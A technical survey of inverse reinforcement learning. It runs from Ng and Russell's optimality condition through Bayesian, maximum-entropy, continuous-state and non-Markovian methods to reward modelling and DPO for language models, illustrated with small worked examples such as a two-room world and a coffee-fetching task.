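# Inverse reinforcement learning in general environments: inferring goals without a finite-state Markov model

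## What standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function (a rule that scores situations as better or worse), and a machine learns by trial and error to collect a high total score. IRL does the reverse, starting with recorded behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. The agent whose behaviour is recorded, usually a human, is called the *demonstrator*, and the system that infers the agent's goals is called the *learner*.

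Ng and Russell (2000) introduced IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for two purposes. One was apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill, such as scrambling an egg, from an expert because nobody can write the reward down by hand. The other was to find out what a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising. For both, a reward function is more useful than a copy of the behaviour because it still applies when circumstances change. If a road closes, a machine that has only copied a driver's turns can't adapt, but one that has learned the driver's dislike of hills and traffic can plan another route.

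The standard theory is poorly suited to the more ambitious use of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to learn what people want in general. It assumes a finite list of states, dynamics that depend only on the current state, and a ready-made record of the demonstrator's actions. The short note *IRL in General Environments* points out that none of these is available when the demonstrator is a person going about an ordinary day. How much this matters depends on which steps of the theory rely on which assumption.

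### Markov decision processes, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment with a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s' | s, a), the chance that state s' comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. An MDP also has a reward function R, which in the simplest version scores each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

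A policy π is a rule for acting, which here picks one action in each state. Its value V(s) is the discounted total of reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π, and it obeys a recursion:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s' | s, π(s)) V(s'), with the sum running over all next states s'.

A second quantity, Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a once in state s and following π from then on. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it picks has the highest Q. This is Bellman's optimality condition. Most of IRL uses it in reverse, starting from a policy assumed to be optimal and inferring rewards that would make it so.

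*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) defines the inverse problem by replacing the reward function in an MDP with a set of observed state–action pairs. The task is to find a reward function under which those pairs could have come from an optimal policy. The learner still knows every state, action and transition probability, as well as the discount factor, so only the reward function is unknown.

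### The Ng–Russell condition

Suppose the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make that policy optimal. To keep the notation short, rename the actions state by state so that a1 always stands for whatever the demonstrator does. The policy is then optimal if and only if

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(−1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R is a column of rewards, one per state. P_a1 is a square table whose entry in row s and column s' is the probability of going from s to s' under the demonstrator's own actions. P_a is the same table for an alternative action a. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sign ≥ applies row by row, so the formula contains one inequality per state for each alternative action.

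The factor (I − γP_a1)^(−1) equals the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + .... Its entry in row s and column s' is the expected number of visits to s' by a demonstrator who starts in s, with later visits discounted. Multiplying it by R gives the value V of every state under the demonstrator's policy. The condition then simplifies to P_a1 V ≥ P_a V, which means that in every state, the chosen action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as any alternative would.

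Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the proof in a few lines. Bellman's condition requires Q(s, a1) ≥ Q(s, a). Both sides contain the same R(s), since the reward depends on the current state and not on the action. R(s) and the factor γ cancel, leaving a comparison of the expected values of the next state. Substituting the matrix expression for V then gives the condition.

### A world of two rooms

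In a simple example, the two states are rooms, A and B. The two actions, "stay" and "move", always succeed. The reward depends on the current room, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The demonstrator moves from A to B and stays there. The problem is to infer what the demonstrator wants.

The demonstrator's action a1 is "move" in A and "stay" in B, so it leads to B from either room. The alternative is "stay" in A and "move" in B, and leads to A from either room. With the rows written one after the other and the columns in the order A, B:

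P_a1 = [0 1; 0 1] and P_a = [1 0; 1 0], so P_a1 − P_a = [−1 1; −1 1].

Next, I − γP_a1 = [1 −0.9; 0 0.1], and its inverse is [1 9; 0 10]. These are the discounted visit counts. A demonstrator who starts in A spends one step there and then a discounted 9 steps in B, and one who starts in B spends a discounted 10 there. The values follow at once:

V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B) and V(B) = 10R(B).

Both rows of P_a1 − P_a subtract V(A) from V(B), so both inequalities reduce to 10R(B) − R(A) − 9R(B) ≥ 0, which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A).

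Every reward with R(B) ≥ R(A) fits the behaviour perfectly. For example, R(A) and R(B) could be 0 and 1, −100 and −99, or 5 and 5. Zero in both rooms also fits, because every policy then earns the same total reward and is therefore optimal. (Qiao and Beling print the condition with a strict >, but their remark that zero satisfies it is true only with ≥.) Observing another thousand steps in B would not change which rewards fit.

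Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and dealt with it by heuristics, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) summarises. Among the rewards that fit, the heuristics prefer one that makes the demonstrator's action better than the runner-up by a wide margin. They also cap the size of rewards and subtract a penalty for large ones, to favour simple answers. Solving a linear program, a routine kind of optimisation problem, then gives the answer. In the two-room example, with rewards capped between −1 and 1, the gap in Q is 0.9 × (R(B) − R(A)) in each room, or 1.8 times the difference in total. If the penalty per unit of reward is below 1.8, the program returns the extreme answer R(A) = −1, R(B) = 1. Above 1.8 it returns zero everywhere. The demonstrator's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the answer reflects the modeller's settings at least as much as the demonstrator's wishes.

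For some purposes, a learner does not need to recover the expert's reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved that its algorithm produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the expert's goal.

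### Demonstrators who make mistakes

A second weakness of the Ng–Russell condition is that one mistake by the demonstrator can cancel the evidence from many good choices. Suppose the record holds ten choices, nine in favour of B and one that leads out of B into A. If every choice was optimal, the nine imply R(B) ≥ R(A) and the other implies R(A) ≥ R(B). Both hold only if R(A) = R(B), so the learner must conclude that the demonstrator does not care which room it is in.

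Later methods replace the demand for optimality with a probability. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, which borrows its formula from statistical physics:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a')), with the sum running over all actions a' available in s.

The demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions but can still choose worse ones. The constant β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. Choices are random at β = 0 and approach perfect optimality as β grows. The likelihood of a whole record is the product of the action probabilities over all observed steps, times the transition probabilities, which do not depend on the reward.

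Let d = R(B) − R(A) in the two-room example. The Q-values of the two actions differ by 0.9d in either room, so with β = 1 the agent chooses in favour of B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9d)). This probability is 71% for d = 1, 50% for d = 0, and 29% for d = −1. The record with one slip in ten is now informative, because its likelihood peaks at d ≈ 2.4, where the formula gives 90%.

Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, combines this likelihood with a prior, which gives the probability of each candidate reward before the learner sees any behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate's probability after the learner has seen the behaviour. Suppose the candidates are d = 1, d = 0 and d = −1, all equally likely at the start, and the demonstrator chooses in favour of B ten times out of ten. The learner then assigns about 97% to d = 1, just under 3% to indifference,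 and roughly one part in ten thousand to a preference for A. The zero reward, which the Ng–Russell condition could never exclude, is now unlikely because an indifferent demonstrator would rarely choose so consistently.

Bayesian IRL thus measures the uncertainty in its answer, which matters a good deal if a machine will act on that answer. However, it requires more computation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that it had worked only in fairly simple environments such as small, discrete MDPs.

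Gleave and Toyer's own subject, maximum causal entropy IRL, arrives at nearly the same formula from a different starting point. It describes each state and action by a few features (distance covered, time spent on hills) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. A policy with the same expected total of every feature as the demonstrator must then earn the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. Many policies match these totals, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them. "Causal" means that each action's randomness is measured given only what the agent could know when it acted. Gleave and Toyer derive that the selected policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) is now the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions, a softened version of the maximum. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, except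 that the demonstrator expects to keep choosing at random in future. In the two rooms this makes no difference, because each room is one step from the other and the gap in Q is 0.9d in both models.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and computes the corresponding soft policy. It then adjusts each weight in proportion to how far the policy's feature total falls short of the demonstrator's, and repeats. Gleave and Toyer show that for linear rewards this is the same as gradient ascent on the likelihood. If the demonstrator is flawless, the weights can grow without limit. For example, a demonstrator who starts in A, goes straight to B and stays there collects a discounted 9 units of "being in B". Every soft policy sometimes leaves B and collects less, so the weight on B keeps rising until a prior or a penalty stops it. The data also can't separate β from the scale of the reward,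 because only their product enters the formula. A demonstrator who cares a lot about the reward but acts carelessly therefore looks the same as one who cares less but acts carefully.

An older and simpler version, maximum entropy IRL, weights each trajectory by the exponential of its total reward. This is correct when actions have deterministic outcomes. Gleave and Toyer warn that when outcomes are random, the modelled demonstrator favours risky shortcuts, as if it could control whether they succeed.

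Economists had independently reached the same mathematics, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that the agent in the economists' model makes no mistakes. Its choices only look random because they depend on private circumstances, small shocks to the appeal of each option, that an outsider cannot see. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like shape, the Boltzmann formula gives the choice probabilities exactly. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves the two models equivalent and concludes that no record of states, actions and next states could be used to distinguish them. So when a person does something that the inferred reward ranks low, we cannot tell from the standard data whether the person made a mistake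 or had a reason that the learner did not see. This is a problem for inferring what people want, as opposed to predicting what they will do.

### Methods in use in 2026

Modern IRL methods no longer rely on the linear programs of 2000 or the hand-picked features of the following decade. Kang describes four of them. *Adversarial IRL* trains a neural network to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's imitation, in a form that lets the researcher recover a reward. *Occupancy matching*, best known through the algorithm GAIL, trains the learner to visit each combination of state and action as often as the demonstrator does. *IQ-Learn* fits the Q function directly and derives the policy and reward from it. *Offline maximum-likelihood IRL* maximises the likelihood using a fixed log of past behaviour, with no further access to the environment. Kang adds his own approach, developed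 with colleagues in 2025, which fits Q and the reward together by gradient descent. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, do not count GAIL as IRL because it never explicitly recovers a reward.

Most of this work uses the maximum entropy idea, which is still applied under that name. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses feature matching to adjust the reward until the resulting policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. Successors to the Ng–Russell approach, such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), study the whole set of rewards that fit the observed behavior without choosing one.

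The largest published application, as far as Rawat and Rust know, is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to estimate a route preference function with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The setting helps to explain this success, because a road network is unusually close to a finite MDP. The map already exists, thousands of drivers pass the same junction, and location traces show which way each of them turned.

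### Where the finite-state Markov assumption does its work

Scale and neural networks have changed how researchers solve the inverse reinforcement learning problem much more than how they formulate it. Kang's data set is still a list of triples (state, action, next state), and the finite-state Markov model behind that list serves five purposes.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the learner can list every state. The matrices in the Ng–Russell condition have a row and a column for each state, so someone must list the states before doing the algebra. Rawat and Rust estimate that the computation needed to solve the linear system grows with the cube of the number of states. Neural networks remove the need for a list, but a designer still decides what counts as a state. A camera in a kitchen can produce too many different images to list, and none of them is labeled as a state.

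A finite-state Markov model also lets the same state recur. Ten choices in the two rooms are strong evidence only because they all concern the same question, whether to be in A or in B. If each choice had arisen in a state that never recurred, the learner would need some further assumption to connect them. People on camera never face exactly the same situation twice, because what came before is always different.

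Standard inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the demonstrator's policy does not depend on the past. Qiao and Beling show that a learner could therefore follow an expert through a task or ask the expert about the same states one by one in any order, and the two likelihoods would differ only by a factor that does not contain the reward, so the order of events carries no information about the goal. But a person who walks back to the front door may be checking the lock or keeping a promise made yesterday, and the learner would need earlier footage to tell which. The assumption is more a convention of the usual algorithms than a requirement of the field. Gleave and Toyer keep to the Markov case in their primer because it is simpler, but they say that the original work on causal entropy by Brian Ziebart and colleagues allowed non-Markovian dynamics and features of whole trajectories.

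Standard inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the state the demonstrator responds to is the same state s that the learner records. The economists' private shocks relax this assumption slightly, but in the standard model the shock at one step must be independent of the shock at the next, given the observed state. Rawat and Rust call that restriction a concession to computation. It rules out private knowledge that persists from one step to the next. For example, a camera may record only a closed cupboard while the person acts on a belief, possibly false, about what is inside.

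Finally, standard IRL assumes that the actions are already labelled. The record contains "move" and "stay" as separate entries, and the Ng–Russell condition also requires a list of every available action, because it compares the chosen action with all the others. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish demonstrations, which include the actions, from observations, which show only the sequence of states. Of the five works they review under IRL, three need demonstrations, one uses observations, and one starts from third-person video. Video of a person consists of pixels, with no labels for where one action stops and the next begins, or for what else the person could have done.

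## State spaces too large to list

Positions, speeds and joint angles vary continuously, so most physical tasks have no finite list of states. Without such a list, two parts of the Ng–Russell method fail, even if the rest of the standard theory, including the Markov property, still holds.

The matrix inverse in the finite-state method needs a row and a column for every state. Dividing each continuous quantity into cells makes the number of states finite, but it can still be far too large. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 coordinates, an angle and a speed for each joint, so ten cells per coordinate make 10^14 states and a matrix with 10^28 entries. Finer cells make the matrix larger still, and in the limit it becomes meaningless because the probability of landing on any exact position is zero.

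The other is the separate reward for each state. On a continuum almost no state recurs, so a learner could assign reward 1 to every point the demonstrator visited and 0 to all others. Every policy has almost no chance of reaching those exact points again, so this reward doesn't distinguish between policies and can't explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The learner needs a rule for applying evidence about one state to others.

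### Dynamics as a table of coefficients

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) derives such a rule from the smoothness of the dynamics. The state is a number s between −1 and 1, such as a position in a corridor, and the set of actions is finite. The learner is given the demonstrator's exact policy but not the dynamics. It can place the agent at any s, take any action and observe where the agent lands. As before, a1 stands for whatever action the demonstrator takes.

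The method describes functions by coefficients, much as an audio engineer describes a sound by the strength of each frequency. It uses an infinite list of functions φ_1, φ_2, ... that are orthonormal, which means that the integral of φ_i² over the corridor is 1 and the integral of φ_i φ_j is 0 whenever i and j differ. The Legendre polynomials are one such list, starting with the constant 1/√2 and the straight line √(3/2)·s. The probability density of the next state is then

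P_a(s' | s) = Σ φ_i(s') Z_ij φ_j(s), with the sum running over all i and j.

Each action a has its own infinite table of coefficients, Z_a. The reward is also written with coefficients, as R(s) = Σ α_k φ_k(s), where the φ_k are the basis functions. Dexter and colleagues prove that if some reward makes the policy optimal, then a reward of this form does too.

To find the density after two steps, one integrates over the state in between. Orthonormality removes every term except the matching ones, and what remains is the ordinary product of the two tables. So r steps of the demonstrator's policy correspond to the r-th power of Z_a1, and the discounted future becomes a geometric series, as it did with finitely many states. The policy is strictly optimal if and only if

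αᵀ F_a φ(s) > 0 for every state s and every other action a, where F_a = Σ γ^r Z_a1^r (Z_a1 − Z_a).

The sum starts at r = 0, and φ(s) is the column of all basis functions evaluated at s. This is the Ng–Russell condition with coefficients in place of probabilities and > in place of ≥, which excludes the zero reward.

For example, suppose that pushing right moves the agent to s' with density (1 + s')/2 and pushing left with density (1 − s')/2, wherever the agent starts, and that the demonstrator always pushes right. Both densities can be written with only the first two Legendre functions, so the condition reduces to 0.82·α_2 > 0. This means the reward must slope upwards on the whole, but the behaviour does not constrain any other coefficient.

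In practice the learner has to estimate the tables. For each action, it draws n starting points at random, takes the action from each, and averages 2φ_i(s')φ_j(s) over the results. It keeps the first k rows and columns and discards the rest. This adds little error if the dynamics are smooth, since the later functions are needed only to represent abrupt changes. If the discarded part is no larger than ε, then (8k²/ε²) log(2k²/δ) samples keep the total error below 2ε with probability 1 − δ. With k = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 138,000 samples per action.

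The condition on α contains one inequality for each of infinitely many states. The algorithm checks only a grid of states, chosen so that every state lies within a distance c of some grid point. A linear program finds the α with the smallest sum of absolute values for which αᵀ F_a φ(s) is at least 1 at every grid point. The expression's rate of change is limited, so it stays positive between grid points too. In the corridor, the program returns R(s) = 1.5s. A demonstrator who cares only about getting beyond s = 0.9 would also push right every time, and the program's answer would not show that this was the goal.

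The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed policy is strictly optimal under the returned reward. That is all "correct" means here. It holds under four conditions:

- Some reward whose coefficients have absolute values summing to 1 makes the demonstrator's action better than every alternative by at least a margin b, in every state.
- The grid is fine enough that cρ < b, where ρ limits how fast the expression can change.
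- The discarded part of each table is small compared with b − cρ.
- The absolute values in each row of each table sum to at most Δ, with Δ < 1/(2γ).

The number of samples then grows as k² log(k/δ)/(b − cρ)².

When the orthonormal basis contains the constant function, the last condition requires a discount factor below one half, so a reward two steps away counts for less than a quarter of its size. This is because every density integrates to 1, which forces one coefficient to equal 1 and makes Δ at least 1. The synthetic test of the full algorithm did not meet the condition. It used γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45, but the theorem requires Δ below 0.71 at that γ. The failure rate still fell with more samples as the formula predicts, so the algorithm probably works in more cases than the proof covers. However, the tests used only randomly generated polynomial dynamics.

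The grid grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Dexter and colleagues think it unlikely that any method can avoid this in general, because finite state spaces grow in the same way. To limit the growth, they assume that the dynamics split into small blocks of coordinates that evolve independently, so the learner can solve each block separately and add up the rewards. This assumption is hard to satisfy in a kitchen, where the cup's movement depends on the hand's.

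### Estimating every reward that fits

The preference for small coefficients again comes from the designer. Some theorists therefore try to estimate the *feasible reward set* instead of choosing one reward. This set contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. In the two-room world, it contains all rewards with R(B) ≥ R(A). Further information about the demonstrator can narrow the set later.

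Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, asked whether a learner can estimate this set when there are very many states. They worked with linear MDPs, a common first model for large problems. A linear MDP has d known features f(s, a) for each state and action, and both the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of those features. There may be infinitely many states, but the same d features describe them all. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this structure lets a learner find a good policy with an amount of data that depends on d and not on the number of states.

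The features are not enough for estimating the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues proved that any algorithm that reliably estimates the set needs a number of expert samples at least proportional to the number of states, even if the expert never randomises and the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state. This dependence disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy. The difficulty lies in the policy because the features relate the dynamics and rewards of different states but not the expert's choices, and each choice the learner has not seen could rule out more rewards. Dexter and colleagues avoided this requirement by assuming that the policy was known.

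Linear rewards can also be too restrictive to capture an expert's preferences. For example, with a single feature, an expert might choose an action with feature value 1 over one with value 0 in one one-step decision, and do the reverse in another. Only a weight of zero makes both choices optimal, so the feasible set contains only the zero reward.

In place of the set, Lazzati and colleagues estimate how badly a given reward fits. Their measure is

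C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r),

where J*(r) is the highest expected total that any policy can earn under r, and J_E(r) is what the expert's policy earns. The feasible set consists of the rewards with C(r) = 0, and the measure also grades the rest. Their example is an expert who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad soup at −1, and so eats the muffin. A reward that puts the cake at 1 and the muffin at 0.99 has C = 0.01, while one that prefers the soup to both by 2 has C = 2. The feasible set excludes both, although the former is nearly right.

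The learner's task becomes classifying each candidate reward r by whether C(r) is below a given threshold. The algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without looking at the expert's data. For each candidate, it then estimates J*(r) by planning with the data from its exploration, estimates J_E(r) from the expert's recorded trajectories, and subtracts the second from the first to estimate C(r). In a linear MDP, the number of expert trajectories it needs grows in proportion to d and does not depend on the number of states.

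However, someone must now propose the candidate rewards. A small C(r) is also weak evidence about anything the expert did not choose. In the same example, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has C = 0.01, though it ranks the cake and the soup in the wrong order. Lazzati and colleagues say that this limit is inherent in IRL and that linear MDPs are too strong an assumption for most real applications. They also say that they ran no experiments.

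Inferring the reward is easier if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. The reward then fixes the probability of every action in every state, including states the learner never sees, so a few weights determine the whole policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case for very general state and action spaces, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They show that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. The gap between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions shrinks at the same rate, down to the gap that the best available weights would leave. Earlier guarantees for IRL gave a rate of 1/√n, which means that a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as much data, rather than ten times. The new guarantees do not require the expert to visit all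 states evenly. However, the result is purely theoretical, and when actions have random outcomes it is not known whether an algorithm can be both statistically optimal and fast enough to run.

### One classifier and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses standard machine-learning tools and does not need linear features. The demonstrator is again Boltzmann-rational, with β = 1, and the data are triples of state, action and next state. The method, GenPQR, starts from the fact that the reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s) explains the behaviour perfectly, where π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. Under this reward, the demonstrator likes doing whatever it tends to do.

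Every other reward that fits differs from this one by a term of the form c(s) − γE[c(s')], where c can be any bounded function of the state. To pick one of them, the modeller adds a normalisation, which requires the weighted average reward in each state s to equal a chosen number g(s). The modeller also chooses the weights μ(a | s) on the actions, which sum to 1 in each state. If the weights are equal and g = 0, rewards average to zero across the actions in every state. If all the weight is on one "anchor" action, such as doing nothing, the reward of that action equals g(s).

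The computation has three steps. A classifier learns to predict the action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π. Regression then solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s', a')],

where s' is the next state and the weights μ are the probabilities of a'. Each round of regression puts the previous estimate of Q into the right-hand side and fits a new one. The error from stopping early shrinks like γ^K after K rounds, so a number of rounds proportional to log n is enough for n data points. Finally, the reward is Q(s, a), minus the μ-weighted average of Q in that state, plus g(s).

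The two rooms show how much the normalisation matters. Suppose the demonstrator values being in B at 1 and being in A at 0, with γ = 0.9 as before. With equal weights and g = 0, the method returns 0.45 for heading to B and −0.45 for heading to A, whichever room the demonstrator is in. This reward predicts the same behaviour as the original and ranks all policies in these rooms correctly. But if the door jams, so that "move" in A achieves nothing, the recovered reward still assigns 0.45 to every attempt, while the original assigns 0. So once circumstances change, the result depends on the choice of normalisation, which cannot be checked against the data.

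The experiments used 100 random seeds to compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method that needs an anchor action, in a synthetic environment with continuous states and deterministic transitions. With 200 trajectories in which the anchor action was rare, GenPQR's mean squared error on the reward was 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error went above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5, because GenPQR learns from transitions under every action and not just the anchor. The anchor's true reward was zero in all of these tests, as the normalisation assumes, so they don't measure how well the method recovers a reward when the modeller has picked a false normalisation.

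The theory also requires the demonstrator to take every action with some positive probability in every state. The error bound grows as the least likely action becomes rarer, so the guarantee is weaker when the demonstrator almost never makes mistakes.

### Doing without a discount factor

All the methods so far either take the discount factor as known or assume a fixed horizon. Wu, Ke and Wu (2023) remove the need for either in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* by assuming that the demonstrator maximises its long-run average reward per step. Their algorithm works in general state and action spaces and alternates between partly improving a policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward to better fit the demonstrator's data. It needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach accuracy ε. They report that on MuJoCo, a set of simulated robotics tasks, it generally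 outperformed existing methods and notably reduced the error in the recovered reward.

A long-run average makes sense only if it doesn't depend on where the agent began. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that under any policy, the process settles into the same long-run pattern from every starting state. This assumption excludes every action with permanent consequences, such as breaking the only cup.

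### The state and the actions still come ready-made

A Markov state can now be almost any mathematical object, so a designer could declare the whole history to be the state. The Markov property then holds in any environment, because the next observation depends only on the current state by definition. But the other conditions become harder to meet. A history keeps growing, so it never settles into a long-run pattern, and the average-reward method no longer applies. A learner using the method of Dexter and colleagues would have to restart the world from an arbitrary history. The theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour comes closest to applying, but it requires many independent trajectories from the same distribution of starting states, and a person's life provides only one. It also requires known features, which would have to describe entire histories.

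These methods also need labeled actions. Some accept continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, instead of choices from a list, but someone must still have measured them.

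## Goals and environments that depend on the past

The past can affect the dynamics or the goal. When it affects the dynamics, the same action in the same state can have different results. For example, a coffee machine works only if someone has filled its tank, so a learner that records only where people stand and which button they press will see the same press succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon. In other cases the dynamics are Markovian but the goal depends on the past. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, mention legal procedures that require people to submit documents in a particular order, so that the value of filing one depends on which came before. They suggest that such tasks may be more common in practice than Markovian ones.

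Wang and Li (2025), in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, treat dynamics that depend on the past as more essential than goals that do. For inverse reinforcement learning, the goals are probably the harder problem. A learner can watch a coffee machine fail and check whether earlier events would have predicted the failure. But it never observes a reward, so it has to infer from behaviour alone both the demonstrator's goal and which past events that goal depends on.

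### Coffee before the office

This example again has two rooms, an office and a kitchen, with the actions "stay" and "move" and γ = 0.9. Anyone who enters the kitchen gets coffee. The demonstrator wants to be in the office after fetching coffee. She starts in the office without coffee, walks to the kitchen, walks back, and stays in the office for the next eight steps.

She left the office once and later chose to stay in it. If the learner considers only rewards that depend on the room, then, as before, both choices can be optimal only if the two rooms have equal rewards, which would mean she doesn't care which room she is in.

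The Boltzmann-rational model avoids the tie but leads to a worse conclusion. Her record contains ten choices, nine in favour of the office (the walk back and eight stays) and one against. The earlier record with one slip in ten had the same numbers, so the likelihood again peaks where the office is better by about 2.4. The learner concludes that she likes the office and made a mistake when she went for coffee. Watching her do the same thing every morning would not help, because a model without memory can't represent that the "mistake" always comes at the start of the day. A robot that pursued the inferred reward for her would sit in the office and never fetch anything. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) cites experiments by Memarian and colleagues in which memoryless IRL failed in this way, often earning no reward.

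A designer could fix this example by adding "has coffee" to the state. But that works only if the designer already knows that coffee matters, and someone who knows which past events matter to a person has already guessed much of her goal.

### The whole history as the state

Treating the whole history as the state requires no such guess and turns any history-dependent process into an MDP. Wang and Li prove that the two kinds of process are equivalent in the sense of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structure-preserving maps. They also write that no one has yet found an algorithm for history-dependent problems that is both commonly accepted and highly effective.

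The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. *BOFormer* (Hung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines a history of n steps as a list of n actions and n observations. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations, there are 100^n such histories, or ten billion for five steps and 10^20 for ten.

No history ever recurs, so the learner needs a rule for applying evidence about one case to others, as it did with continuous states. Without such a rule, the learner could assign a reward of 1 to each history the demonstrator went through and 0 to every other. Her behaviour would be optimal under this reward whatever she did, but the reward gives no basis for predicting what she will do next, because her future histories will all be new. The choice of rule therefore largely determines which goal the learner infers.

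One option is to let a neural network find the rule. Hung and colleagues did this for an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, choosing which experiment to run next when several objectives compete. The usual summary of past results is not enough for this problem, because the same experiment can improve the outcome by different amounts in two situations with identical summaries. Their system therefore feeds the sequence of past choices and results to a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. It consistently did better than both hand-designed rules and other learned methods. Unlike an inverse learner, however, it had an unlimited supply of artificial training problems and received the reward at every step during training.

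### Reward inference for language models

Language models are the largest case in which researchers routinely treat the history as the state. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) defines the state as the text so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the text. The reward function is missing, so researchers must infer it from human data.

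More recent papers set up the problem in the same way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses no discounting and gives a reward only when the text ends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Even with 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 different 100-token texts, so almost no long text ever recurs.

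The usual evidence about the reward consists of comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt x and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula for a single choice between two options. A response that scores 2 points higher should be chosen 88% of the time. The learner adjusts r until the recorded choices become likely. The resulting r scores whole texts, which are whole histories.

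Sun and van der Schaar count this procedure as IRL because it infers goals from human feedback. This is a looser sense than Ng and Russell's, since the annotator answers a question that someone else designed rather than acting in an environment. The setup has practical advantages because choosing between two responses takes far less effort than writing an ideal one, and the learner has the exact set of options the annotator chose from.

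The reward model still has to generalise from the texts that annotators compared to all the others. It does so through embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained language model uses to represent texts. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, r(x, y) = wᵀφ(x, y), so a comparison between two texts changes the score of every text with a similar embedding. Pretraining on a large body of text thus determines which histories are treated as alike, before anyone collects preferences. This probably explains much of the method's success. It also means that the learner may have trouble with texts that have similar embeddings but that people value differently, such as a correct proof and the same proof with one wrong sign.

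*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. In the simplified derivation that Sun and van der Schaar give, the best policy π writes a text with probability proportional to exp(βr), so

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = (1/β)(log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x)).

The learner can therefore fit the policy directly to the annotators' choices and compute the reward from the policy's log-probabilities. GenPQR used the same relation when it started from the reward log π(a | s).

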